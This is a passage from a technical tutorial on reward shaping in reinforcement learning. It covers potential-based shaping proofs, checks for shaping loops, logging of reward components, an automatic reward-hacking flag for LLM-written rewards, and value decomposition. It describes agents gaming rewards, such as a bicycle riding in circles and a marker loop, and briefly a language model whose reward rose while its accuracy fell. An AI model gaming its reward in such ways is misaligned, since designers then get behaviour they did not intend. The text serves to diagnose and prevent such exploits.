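The agent gains shaping reward by moving to a state of higher potential and loses it by moving back. Any function of the state can serve as the potential, such as the negative distance to the goal.

### Why potential-based shaping cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based term $F$ to any task reward $R$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved a converse, which the lecture notes *Inverse RL* spell out. If $F$ is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no policy that is optimal under $R + F$ is optimal under $R$. In 1975, Porteus had already established a result similar to the first, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.

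The first result follows from adding up $F$ over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the episode never ends, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can change. Two policies with the same starting states therefore collect the same expected shaping return, so $\Delta F$ is zero.

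The same cancellation works from any point in an episode. Suppose $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows that shaping changes this value to $Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. Near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

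### Checking loops

Without discounting, potential-based shaping adds up to $\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$ along a path, which is zero whenever the path returns to its starting state. So if $F$ doesn't sum to zero around even one loop, it is not potential-based.

A bonus for each visit to a place fails this check. In the marker example, stepping onto a marker adds 0.2 and stepping off adds nothing, so the two-step loop sums to 0.2. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a soccer robot with the same problem. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. Subtracting 0.2 each time the agent leaves a marker would fix the marker bonus. The potential would then be 0.2 on a marker and 0 everywhere else.

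The best-known failure of this kind involves a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they rewarded the bicycle for approaching the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Part of each lap took it towards the goal, so it collected a positive total shaping reward on every lap.

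Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states in which each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, one step forward and one step back earn a net 1 point. If there is no discounting and no deadline, an agent can go back and forth until it has earned more than the goal is worth. The repaired version also subtracts 3 for each step away. The potentials along the row are then 0, 3, 6 and 9, and going back and forth loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

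The designer should run the check on the sum of all the shaping terms, because terms that fail it individually can pass when combined. For example, a bonus for approaching the goal and a penalty for retreating each fail alone, but they cancel around any loop if they are equal in size.

The state also has to include everything that $F$ depends on. If each marker gives its bonus only once, $F$ depends on which markers the agent has already used, so the state must record them. Once the agent uses a marker, it can never return to a state where that marker is unused. No loop therefore includes a bonus, and the term passes the loop check, but it can still change the best policy through the way episodes end.

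### Comparing paths under discounting

With discounting, even shaping that can't change the best policy can have loops that don't sum to zero. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent can stand still in a state with potential −10. Each step there gives $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ points of shaping reward, so standing there forever gives a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10 points. Leaving at once for a final state with potential zero also gives 10 points, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

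The designer therefore needs to compare two paths with the same start, end and number of steps $n$. If $F$ is potential-based, its discounted sum along both paths is $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. The marker bonus also fails this check. An agent next to a marker can wait for two steps and earn nothing, or step onto the marker and back and earn 0.2.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, turn these comparisons into a version of calculus. In physics, the energy needed to lift an object against gravity depends on the difference in height, not on the route, and a force with this property is the gradient of a potential. Jenner and colleagues treat states as points in a network and define $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as the discounted gradient of $\Phi$ along the connection from $s$ to $s'$. The return of a path corresponds to a line integral, which sums a force along a route.

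They also define a discounted curl, which gives a local version of the path check. It compares pairs of two-step paths that leave the same state $s$, pass through different states $u$ and $v$, and meet again at $e$. Leaving out the actions, the curl is zero if

$$F(s,u) + \gamma F(u,e) = F(s,v) + \gamma F(v,e)$$

Jenner and colleagues call such a pair of paths a diamond. If any two moves from the same state can form the first halves of a diamond, and the two sides of every diamond are equal, then $F$ is potential-based. An environment in which the agent can undo every move in one step meets the first condition, because both paths can return to $s$. The condition may fail for a robot with momentum or a task with final states that the agent cannot leave.

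The path check can pass an $F$ that changes the best policy if paths separate and never meet again. Jenner and colleagues describe an agent on a number line that must move one step further from zero each time, so it can't turn back after its first step. No two different paths share both ends, so every possible $F$ passes, including one that gives a point for each step to the right and nothing for steps to the left. A stricter check avoids this problem by requiring all endless paths from the same state to have the same discounted total. Jenner and colleagues prove that an $F$ meets this requirement exactly when it comes from a bounded potential.

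### Fitting a potential to logged transitions

Comparing paths by hand is impractical when a long program or a neural network computes $F$. The designer can instead log many transitions, each with its state $s_i$, next state $s'_i$ and shaping reward $F_i$, and look for the potential that explains them best. This means choosing $\Phi$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \big[F_i - \gamma\Phi(s'_i) + \Phi(s_i)\big]^2$$

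With few states, this is an ordinary linear regression with one unknown per state. If the states are images or continuous measurements, a neural network can represent $\Phi$. After fitting, the quantity inside the brackets is the residual, the part of the shaping reward that the fitted potential does not explain.

Jenner and colleagues prove that, in a finite network, any reward splits in exactly one way into a potential-based part and a part with zero divergence. Zero divergence means that, at every state, the weighted rewards on outgoing transitions add up to $\gamma$ times those on incoming transitions. Among all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, the one with zero divergence has the smallest weighted sum of squares. The regression's residual is therefore the zero-divergence part of the reward, with each transition weighted by how often it appears in the log.

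For the undiscounted marker loop, the best fit puts the marker's potential 0.1 above that of the neighbouring state, which accounts for +0.1 on the way in and −0.1 on the way out. The actual rewards are 0.2 and 0, so the residual is 0.1 on both steps. The residuals add up to 0.2 around the loop, as $F$ does, because potential differences cancel around an undiscounted loop. A large residual therefore identifies the loop that gives the agent extra reward, although the fit may spread the bonus over several steps.

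A small residual can also result from too little data. One trajectory through $N + 1$ different states provides only $N$ transitions for $N + 1$ unknown potentials, so the regression can fit any $F$ perfectly. This often happens with continuous states, which rarely repeat exactly. The designer should calculate the residual on transitions left out of the fit, and the log should include transitions from several policies whose paths cross. The fit should also set the potential to zero in final states. Otherwise, the residual can be small even when $F$ includes a bonus for ending in a particular final state, and such a bonus can change the best policy.

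Finally, the designer can add up the discounted residuals in each episode and average the totals separately for the exploit and the reference policy. If both start from the same states and final potentials are zero, the difference between the two averages equals $\Delta F$. Even a small residual can matter, because an unexplained 0.01 points per step adds up to 10 points over a thousand undiscounted steps.

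### Interpreting a pass or a failure

If $F$ passes this check, an exploit that is optimal under $R + F$ is also optimal under $R$, so the task reward is flawed. The check is also useful when the exploit isn't optimal. When $\Delta F$ is zero, an exploit that beats the reference under the shaped reward beats it by the same margin under $R$, which rules out a shaping artifact. If the exploit scores lower than the reference, the learner is stuck at a suboptimal policy.

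Failing the loop check is much weaker evidence. The converse theorem guarantees only that $F$ would change the best policy in some environment with some task reward, which may not be the designer's own. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task, and these include more than potential-based shaping. For example, if the bonus for entering a marker were 0.01, it would still fail the loop check, but re-entering a marker takes two steps, with a total penalty of 0.02, so the agent would lose reward by looping.

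Knowing part of the environment may not be enough to show that a shaping term that fails the check is harmless. Ng and colleagues proved the converse for designers who know nothing about which states can follow which, so their proof allows environments where the agent can jump from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues prove it under a weaker assumption. They require only that, wherever two different next states are possible, the designer can't rule out that the agent has a separate action leading to each. Their motivating case is a designer who knows that the environment is a grid but not where its walls are. If the term fails the check, the designer still has to measure the two returns for the exploit at hand or retrain without the term.

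### When a pass misleads

A shaping term can change the best policy even when the code computes it as $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes an agent that chooses between two final states. One gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

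The error comes from the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which depends on where the agent finishes. Grześ therefore requires a potential of zero wherever an episode stops, so that the last step subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but this fails because the states just before the end can have different potentials too. Without discounting, final states can have any potential as long as they all have the same one.

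This condition matters for the one-time markers. The intended route finishes with four used markers and a potential of 0.8, while the shortcut through the wall finishes with none. If the agent keeps the 0.8 points, the markers still hide the flaw in $R$. If the shaping term takes the points back at the goal, the shortcut scores higher under both rewards. The progress term in the CARLA driving reward has a similar fault if it counts as shaping. Its one point per metre is the change in a potential, the distance completed, so driving back and forth earns nothing. But when a crash ends the episode, the car keeps the points it has earned.

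At a time limit, the correct final potential depends on whether the algorithm treats the limit as the end of the episode. If the algorithm sets the value after the cutoff to zero, the final potential must also be zero. If it bootstraps from its value estimate for the next state, that estimate already contains $-\Phi(s_N)$, which cancels the leftover term, so setting the potential to zero would introduce an error.

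Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode is correct, but it can still make learning harder. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 250 steps. In some set-ups the potentials were large and negative, so resetting the potential to zero at the time limit produced a large positive reward. Some agents then kept returning to where an earlier episode had run out of time, and did not learn to reach the goal within the training budget.

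A mismatched discount factor also breaks the cancellation. Designers sometimes write the shaping term as $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ and then train with $\gamma$ below 1. The term is equal to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is harmless, but the rest rewards every step that ends in a state of high potential. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 100 near the goal, the agent earns 1 point per step for staying there. The discount factor in $F$ should match the learning algorithm's, and the designer should use the same factor to add up logged shaping rewards. With a different factor, the totals can differ between policies even when the shaping is harmless. If the algorithm clips the shaped reward, the potentials may not cancel.

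Some designers also let the potential change during training, for example by learning it alongside the policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, note that earlier proofs assumed fixed potentials, which is often untrue in practice. They prove that the guarantee still holds if $F$ has the form $\gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$, where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent is in each state. The agent then loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving. Code that recalculates both potentials at every step breaks this rule. If a state's potential rises from 5 to 8 while the agent is there, the agent gains 5 for arriving (before discounting) and loses 8 for leaving.

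Potentials that depend on the agent's actions need more caution. Forbes and colleagues review a method that learns such potentials to imitate an arbitrary reward. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this method preserves the best first action of an episode but not necessarily the best later ones. For potentials of any kind, Forbes and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same if the expected value of $\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N - \Phi_t$ doesn't depend on the action at time $t$.

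Bonuses that would otherwise fail this condition, such as rewards for visiting unfamiliar states, can be repaired. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when a penalty subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. Early in training, this large penalty can teach the agent to avoid states near the end of an episode.

### How harmless shaping steers early learning

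The guarantee concerns the best policies and the ranking of the others, and an agent in training may be far from the best policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows exactly what potential-based shaping does in the meantime. The proof uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate by a fraction of the error

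$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Wiewiora compares two learners that have the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$. The other receives no shaping but starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. On the first update, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first learner's error. The second learner's estimates are higher by $\Phi(s')$ in the next state and by $\Phi(s)$ in the current one, which changes its error by the same amount. Both learners therefore change their estimates equally, and the same argument applies to every later update.

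The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates within a state. Most common methods of choosing actions meet this condition, including taking the highest-rated action most of the time and a random one otherwise. The exact equivalence requires a fixed potential.

Potential-based shaping therefore acts like an initial estimate of each state's value. Suppose a robot's potential is minus the straight-line distance to its goal, and a wall stands in the way. The robot starts with a high estimate for the spot on the wrong side of the wall, so it may keep going there until experience lowers the estimate. $\Delta F$ is zero and $\Delta R$ is negative, so the learner is stuck on a suboptimal policy, even though the behaviour looks like a shaping artifact. More exploration or a potential that accounts for the wall may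 help.

This early influence can last a long time. Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, the time grows only polynomially when the estimates are too high.

An agent can learn slowly even with a perfect potential. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable return from each state as its potential, which gives every optimal action a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action a negative one. Müller and Kudenko tried this on a 25-by-25 grid. When the initial estimates were all 1 or all −1, the agent failed to converge within 100,000 steps. If the estimates start at 1, the agent has to try every action, because untried actions look better than optimal ones. If they start at −1, a poor action can look better than the untried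 alternatives, so the agent repeats it. The agent learned quickly when the estimates started at zero, although its performance took longer to settle.

Discounting can also make individual shaping rewards misleading. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step from a state with a potential of 100 receives a negative shaping reward if it raises the potential by less than about 1.01, even though it is progress. Such penalties in the log are not enough to conclude that the shaping has changed the goal.

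*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms made a simulated humanoid robot learn only marginally faster than ordinary shaping did. Their main advantage was that they were much less sensitive to scaling, which made them easier to tune. This fits the theorem, because multiplying a potential by a constant gives another potential, so the best policies stay the same at any scale.

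## Logging the return of each reward component

A designer can also look for the cause of an exploit during training by recording each reward term separately. This takes almost no extra work because the environment already calculates the terms before adding them up. Plotting the return from each term, called its component return, can reveal a developing exploit before anyone watches the agent and help the designer decide which term to examine first.

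### What to record

The log needs one row per episode, with the following columns.

| Column | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Each term's raw return, before weighting | Tracks behaviour even if the weights change |
| Each term's weighted return | Tracks what the agent earned |
| Number of steps on which each term was nonzero | Separates one large payment from many small ones |
| Episode length | Separates earning faster from earning for longer |
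| Reason the episode ended | Separates success, failure and running out of time |
| A success measure that is not part of the reward | Provides a check on the reward as a whole |

The raw return matters because some set-ups change the reward weights during training. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for training simulated robots that can rescale reward terms as the policy improves. If a term's weight doubles, its weighted return doubles even when the robot moves exactly as before.

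The success measure should also use different evidence than the task reward does. In the marker example, a measure based on the goal sensor would count the shortcut through the wall as a success, but one that checks the agent's position would not.

### Returning the reward as a vector

The simplest way to keep the terms apart is to have the environment return them as a vector, meaning a list of numbers, instead of a sum. MO-Gymnasium, a Python library for reinforcement learning with several objectives, works this way. For the marker task, the code could be:

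```python
# At the end of the environment's step function
reward = np.array([reached_goal, 1, entered_marker], dtype=np.float32)
return obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info

# In the training script
env = LinearReward(env, weight=np.array([10, -0.01, 0.2]))
```

The vector holds the raw values: whether the agent reached the goal, a 1 for every step, and whether it entered a marker. `LinearReward` multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, so the agent still trains on a single number. The library's `MORecordEpisodeStatistics`, described in MO-Gymnasium's *Vector Wrappers*, records the return and discounted return of every component, along with the episode length. The designer has to apply it before `LinearReward`, because `LinearReward` outputs only the sum.

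Converting an existing environment to report its reward components separately can take one line. A poster by Alegre, Nowé and colleagues shows the change for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. The original code subtracts a control cost from a forward reward, and the new code puts the two in an array.

If the training code accepts only a single number as the reward, the environment can report the separate terms in the dictionary of diagnostic information it returns at each step. HalfCheetah in Gymnasium, the standard library of environments, reports its forward reward this way. `RewardSum`, in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, can add up several named rewards over each episode.

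### What robotics frameworks log

Robotics frameworks now do much of this automatically. According to mjlab's *Rewards* documentation, the designer registers each term with a name and a weight, and the framework logs the term's episode total under that name. By default it multiplies the raw value by the weight and by the duration of a time step, so that returns don't depend on how finely the simulator divides time. mjlab's *Metrics* page describes separate measurements that have no weight and don't affect training. One setting keeps only the value from the last step of the episode, which suits a yes-or-no success measure. mjlab also distinguishes time limits from failures. It adopted the design of the framework described in *Isaac Lab* (2025). That framework can also log reward contributions and causes of termination term by term.

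The logged values can be misleading because mjlab divides each term's total by the episode duration. An agent that loops on a marker for 180 steps before taking the 20-step route to the goal still earns 10 points for the goal in every episode. But averaged over the steps of the episode, the goal reward falls from 0.5 to 0.05, as if the agent were failing nine times out of ten. The time penalty averages −0.01 either way, so the log doesn't show the extra penalty for the delay. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, from another training framework, warns that a reward normalised by episode length is hard to read as performance, and recommends the success rate instead. The distortion arises only if the code divides by each episode's actual duration rather than a fixed maximum, so the designer should check which it uses.

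*Developing Custom Reward Functions*, from the walking-robot framework LeggedGym-Ex, shows code that deletes any reward term with a weight of zero. A designer who sets a term's weight to zero to monitor it without affecting training will therefore find no record of it. The framework can also clip the total reward after recording the terms, so that they no longer add up to what the agent received. Logging the final reward in its own column makes this discrepancy visible.

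### Reading the curves

The most useful warning sign is a shaping return that keeps rising while the task return and success rate stay flat. Shaping artifacts usually begin this way, with the agent getting better at something other than the task. Ordinary learning under a sparse reward also looks like this at first, because the task return can't rise until the agent succeeds. For example, an agent that has learned to fetch a key but not yet to open the door with it earns more shaping reward and no more task reward.

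The designer can often tell whether the agent is learning or exploiting a loop by checking which events produce the extra shaping reward. An agent that reaches later and later markers as training continues is probably learning, while one that enters the same marker more and more often has probably found a loop. The shaping-return curve is easier to interpret with potential-based shaping, because the discounted shaping return depends only on the starting state, so a steady rise suggests a bug or a change in where episodes start.

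A falling success rate is stronger evidence of a shaping exploit than a flat one, because slow learning can also produce a flat rate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model trained on a sum of reward terms, some of which rewarded behaviours other than answering correctly. At step 1,302 of training, the total reward was still rising while accuracy on held-out questions fell. Unstable training can also lower the success rate, but it would usually lower the shaping return as well.

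When the task return rises and the separate success measure falls, the exploit more likely comes from the task reward. The shortcut through the wall would produce this pattern if the agent learned it. The success measure could also be wrong. For example, it might check only the final step, when the robot puts the finished object down one step earlier. Watching a few episodes usually shows which explanation is right.

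Lengthening episodes are another warning sign, because any term that adds a positive reward at each step gives the agent a reason to delay the end of the episode. But longer episodes can also mean that a robot learning to balance is falling less often. The reason for termination distinguishes these cases. More time-outs are a good sign if they replace falls in a balancing task, but a bad sign if they replace arrivals at the goal in the marker task.

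Episode length needs its own column in the log because the component returns alone can't show whether a robot is behaving differently or just staying up longer. *DrEureka* (2024), which uses a language model to write rewards for robots, prints a log of ten successive readings in which a balance reward rises from 8 to 180, a height reward rises from 12 to 222, and the penalty for unsmooth actions grows from 1 to 72. All three would grow if the robot behaved the same way at each step but stayed up longer. They would also grow if it moved better but less smoothly within episodes of the same length.

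The third sign is one event firing many times in an episode. The marker loop is an example, and counting distinct markers as well as entries makes it obvious. But some tasks require repetition, such as a walking robot's footsteps or a sorting robot's pick-ups. A flickering contact sensor can also record a single touch as dozens. If every flicker earns reward, this is a loophole even if the agent has not yet learned to use it.

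It helps to log these quantities throughout training, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) did in *Eureka*. Their system prompts GPT-4 to write reward code that returns each term by name, then tracks every term and a separate task score at intermediate checkpoints. They point out that the task score alone does not show why a reward works or fails.

Checkpoints also help date the exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparing only the start and end of training can lead readers to mistake when a shortcut is obvious for when it first appeared. It recommends finding a period when the shortcut is absent or weak, a sharp rise, and a later period when the behaviour still earns reward. A checkpoint from the first period is a good candidate for the reference policy.

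These statistics don't show what the agent is physically doing. *RDA* (2026) describes a reward-design system that examines images of the agent's behaviour to diagnose failures, whereas Eureka receives only numerical summaries of each term. A designer can likewise record and examine video of the episodes with the highest shaping return and the lowest task return.

### An automatic flag and its false alarms

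Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, turned the first warning sign into an automatic rule. They asked a language model, mainly Claude Haiku 4.5, to write shaping rewards for agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. Its actions are turning, moving forward, picking up, dropping or using an object, and signalling that it is done. In the DoorKey-8×8 task, it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents trained without shaping almost never completed this task.

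Given a description of the task, the language model writes a Python function that calculates the shaped reward. An agent trains on this reward for 500 episodes using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The system then sends the success rate, the mean reward and any warnings back to the language model, which revises the code. After up to three rounds, a new agent trains on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

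Wang and colleagues flag possible reward hacking when the mean shaped reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. Reaching the goal in MiniGrid earns at most 1 point, so with a success rate below 0.2, the task reward contributes less than 0.2 to the mean and the shaping term has to supply the rest. They call the rule a heuristic, not proof of reward hacking.

In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the generated code gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Twenty-six forward steps are enough to pass the 0.5 threshold, and 50 match the largest possible goal reward. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, so the agent stops collecting these bonuses. The circling is very probably a shaping artifact, but confirming this would require comparing the returns of a circling agent and a successful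 one.

Average success on DoorKey-8×8 over ten training runs rose from 58% with the language model's first attempt to 98% with the revised rewards. On KeyCorridor, a harder task with a locked room, success rose from 31% to 87%. The revision prompt also contained a general list of mistakes to avoid, so these gains do not show that the flag works. When Wang and colleagues kept the list but removed the specific warnings, success was 88% on DoorKey-8×8 and 71% on KeyCorridor. With ten runs per condition, neither difference from the full system was statistically clear.

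In separate tests with three runs each, success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor and from 93% to 95% on DoorKey-8×8 when only the flag was removed. It stayed at 100% on a smaller DoorKey task. Wang and colleagues suggest that false alarms had caused the language model to rewrite rewards that were working. They kept the flag partly because they considered it a modest safeguard on a fourth task, UnlockPickup, but success there was also slightly higher without the flag (25%) than with it (21%).

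But the KeyCorridor result is very noisy. When Wang and colleagues also removed a detector for stalled learning, success fell from 71% to 18%, even though the detector needs more than 1,000 episodes of data and so could never have fired in a 500-episode trial. Raising the reward threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 should have reduced false alarms, yet KeyCorridor success went from 53% to 48% in another set of runs. The experiments give little reason to think that the flag improves the final agent, and only weak evidence that the flag makes the agent worse.

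The rule could raise a false alarm. One of the revised DoorKey rewards had milestone bonuses of 0.5, so an agent that collected the bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door would earn 1 point per episode before it ever reached the goal. The rule would flag it for reward hacking even though it had only the last stage left to learn. Wang and colleagues advise raising the threshold or disabling the flag when the agent is visibly making progress.

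The rule can also miss a badly designed bonus. In the same DoorKey run, the first version of the reward gave the agent 0.01 per step for holding the key, which Wang and colleagues identify as a fault. The agent still succeeded in 29% of episodes, so the rule could not flag the bonus.

A longer trial gives a slow learner more time to succeed. Extending the trials from 500 to 800 episodes raised KeyCorridor success from 40% to 100%, though again with only three runs at each length.

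The flag failed more plainly on HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot. These tasks reward movement at every step and have no definition of success, so the code recorded every episode as a failure. Mean rewards were around 2,000, so the flag fired in every round, and the language model removed useful shaping terms in response. The code should have recorded success as missing instead of zero.

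For these tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the flag with a check that warns if the return hardly changes or falls by more than 10% between the two halves of a trial. This stopped the false alarms but didn't reliably improve performance. Hopper agents trained on the default reward had a mean return of 882, against 525 for agents trained for the same total number of episodes with rewards revised by the original system. The new check also can't detect a successful exploit, because the return rises as an agent learns one.

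### Why a large share of the return proves little

Per-term totals show which terms contribute most to the return, but the largest term may not be the cause of the exploit. Zakka and colleagues say that these totals make it straightforward to see which terms "dominate training". However, an agent learns from differences between the results of its actions, and a term that has the same value whatever the agent does creates no such difference.

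Suppose the designer of the marker task adds a 50-point bonus at the start of every episode. The table compares the loop with the intended route.

| Term | Loop | Share of the loop's return | Intended route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting bonus | 50.0 | 74% | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Markers | 20.0 | 29% | 0.8 | +19.2 |
| Goal | 0.0 | 0% | 10.0 | −10.0 |
| Time penalty | −2.0 | −3% | −0.2 | −1.8 |
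| Total | 68.0 | 100% | 60.6 | +7.4 |

The starting bonus makes up almost three quarters of the loop's return, but deleting it would not change the loop's 7.4-point lead, which comes entirely from the markers. To find the term that favours an exploit, the designer should therefore compare each component's return under the exploit with its return under the reference policy, and ignore its share of the total.

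A more realistic example is the `is_alive` term in mjlab, a survival bonus that adds a fixed amount for every step on which the robot has not failed. If every episode lasts 200 steps, the bonus is the same for all policies and can't change which is best. But in the marker task, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the bonus would create a strong incentive to delay. At 0.1 per step, it would add 20 points to the loop's return and only 2 to the intended route's.

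In its prompt, DrEureka advises the language model to rescale any reward component that is much larger than the others. This may make training more stable, but shrinking a term that is equal for all policies won't remove an exploit. DrEureka also tells the model that the agent cannot optimise a component whose value hardly changes during training, and suggests rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. That can be wrong when the component is a penalty that the agent has already learned to avoid.

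Component returns include only the rewards a policy actually received, so they can miss the effect of a penalty the agent has learned to avoid. For example, a driving agent that loses 100 points for a collision may learn within the first few hundred episodes never to collide. The collision term then logs zero for the rest of training, and comparing two policies that both avoid collisions shows no difference in that term. Yet if the designer deletes it, the agent may start hitting other cars to save time. Detecting the penalty's effect requires comparing the rewards of alternative actions in the same state, or retraining without the term.

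## Measuring which component drives the agent's choices

The designer can detect the effect of a penalty the agent has learned to avoid by estimating the future reward from each term separately, for both the chosen action and the alternatives.

### A separate value for each reward term

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split an action's expected return, or Q-value, by reward term, a technique known as value decomposition. Suppose the agent trains on a weighted sum of $m$ terms, $r = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_m r_m$. The component Q-value for term $i$ counts only the reward from that term:

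$$Q_i^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\Big]$$

Putting the weighted sum into the definition of the full Q-value gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i r_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

where every expectation has the same starting state, first action and policy. The middle step works because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The result holds for any policy, and each term can depend on the state in a complicated way, but it fails if the code clips the total reward. Adding up the weighted components that belong to the task reward gives $Q_R$, and adding up the shaping components gives $Q_F$.

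All the component values have to describe the same policy. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, ensure this with a modified form of Q-learning. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ that earns $r_i$ from term $i$, their algorithm moves the estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ towards

$$r_i + \gamma Q_i(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s', a')$$

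with the weights already included in the rewards. Every component therefore uses the next action with the highest total value. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions and under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the estimates converge to the component values of the optimal policy.

An older algorithm, HRA, estimates each component's value using the next action that is best for that component alone. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stopped directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall until the episode ran out, collecting neither gold nor treasure. The estimate for gold was computed as if the agent would fetch gold after hitting the wall, and the estimate for treasure as if it would open the chest. Together, they made hitting the wall look better than opening the chest at once, which would have ended the episode.

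MacGlashan and colleagues extended value decomposition to actor-critic algorithms, in which one network estimates Q-values and another chooses actions. The Q-network gets one output per reward term, and the actor still learns from the weighted sum. In tests on eight simulated control tasks, a simple version performed worse than soft actor-critic, the algorithm it modifies. After two corrections to how the Q-networks learn, it matched or exceeded soft actor-critic.

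If the simulator can restart from a saved state, a designer can estimate component values for a trained agent without retraining it. The designer freezes the policy, restarts from the state in question, forces the chosen action, and lets the policy finish the episode. The designer then adds up each term's discounted reward and averages the totals over repeated runs. This also works for algorithms that don't learn Q-values.

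If a network supplies the estimates, the designer should compare them with the component returns in the training log. MacGlashan and colleagues found a mismatch this way in Lunar Lander, a simulation of a spacecraft landing on a pad. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing bonus. The agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the network could not predict how soon the bonus would arrive. The predictions improved when the observations included the time since the craft stopped moving. The sign of an estimate can also reveal an error. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive estimates for terms that can only subtract points. They traced these to small optimiser errors early in training, which later updates amplified.

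### Comparing two actions term by term

To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$ in state $s$, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the component values of one from those of the other. They call the resulting list a reward difference explanation, or RDX:

$$\Delta_i(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry is a reason to choose $a_1$, and a negative entry is a reason to choose $a_2$.

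In the marker example, suppose the agent starts between a marker and a one-way door. Stepping onto the marker begins the loop, while going through the door commits the agent to the 20-step route to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an algorithm that keeps bootstrapping at the time limit, the weighted component values are as follows.

| Term | Loop | Head for the goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
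| Markers | 10.05 | 0.73 | +9.32 |
| Goal | 0.00 | 8.26 | −8.26 |
| Time penalty | −1.00 | −0.18 | −0.82 |
| Total | 9.05 | 8.81 | +0.24 |

The agent loops because the markers add 9.32 points, slightly more than the 9.08 points of task reward it gives up. The total alone would show only that the agent slightly prefers looping.

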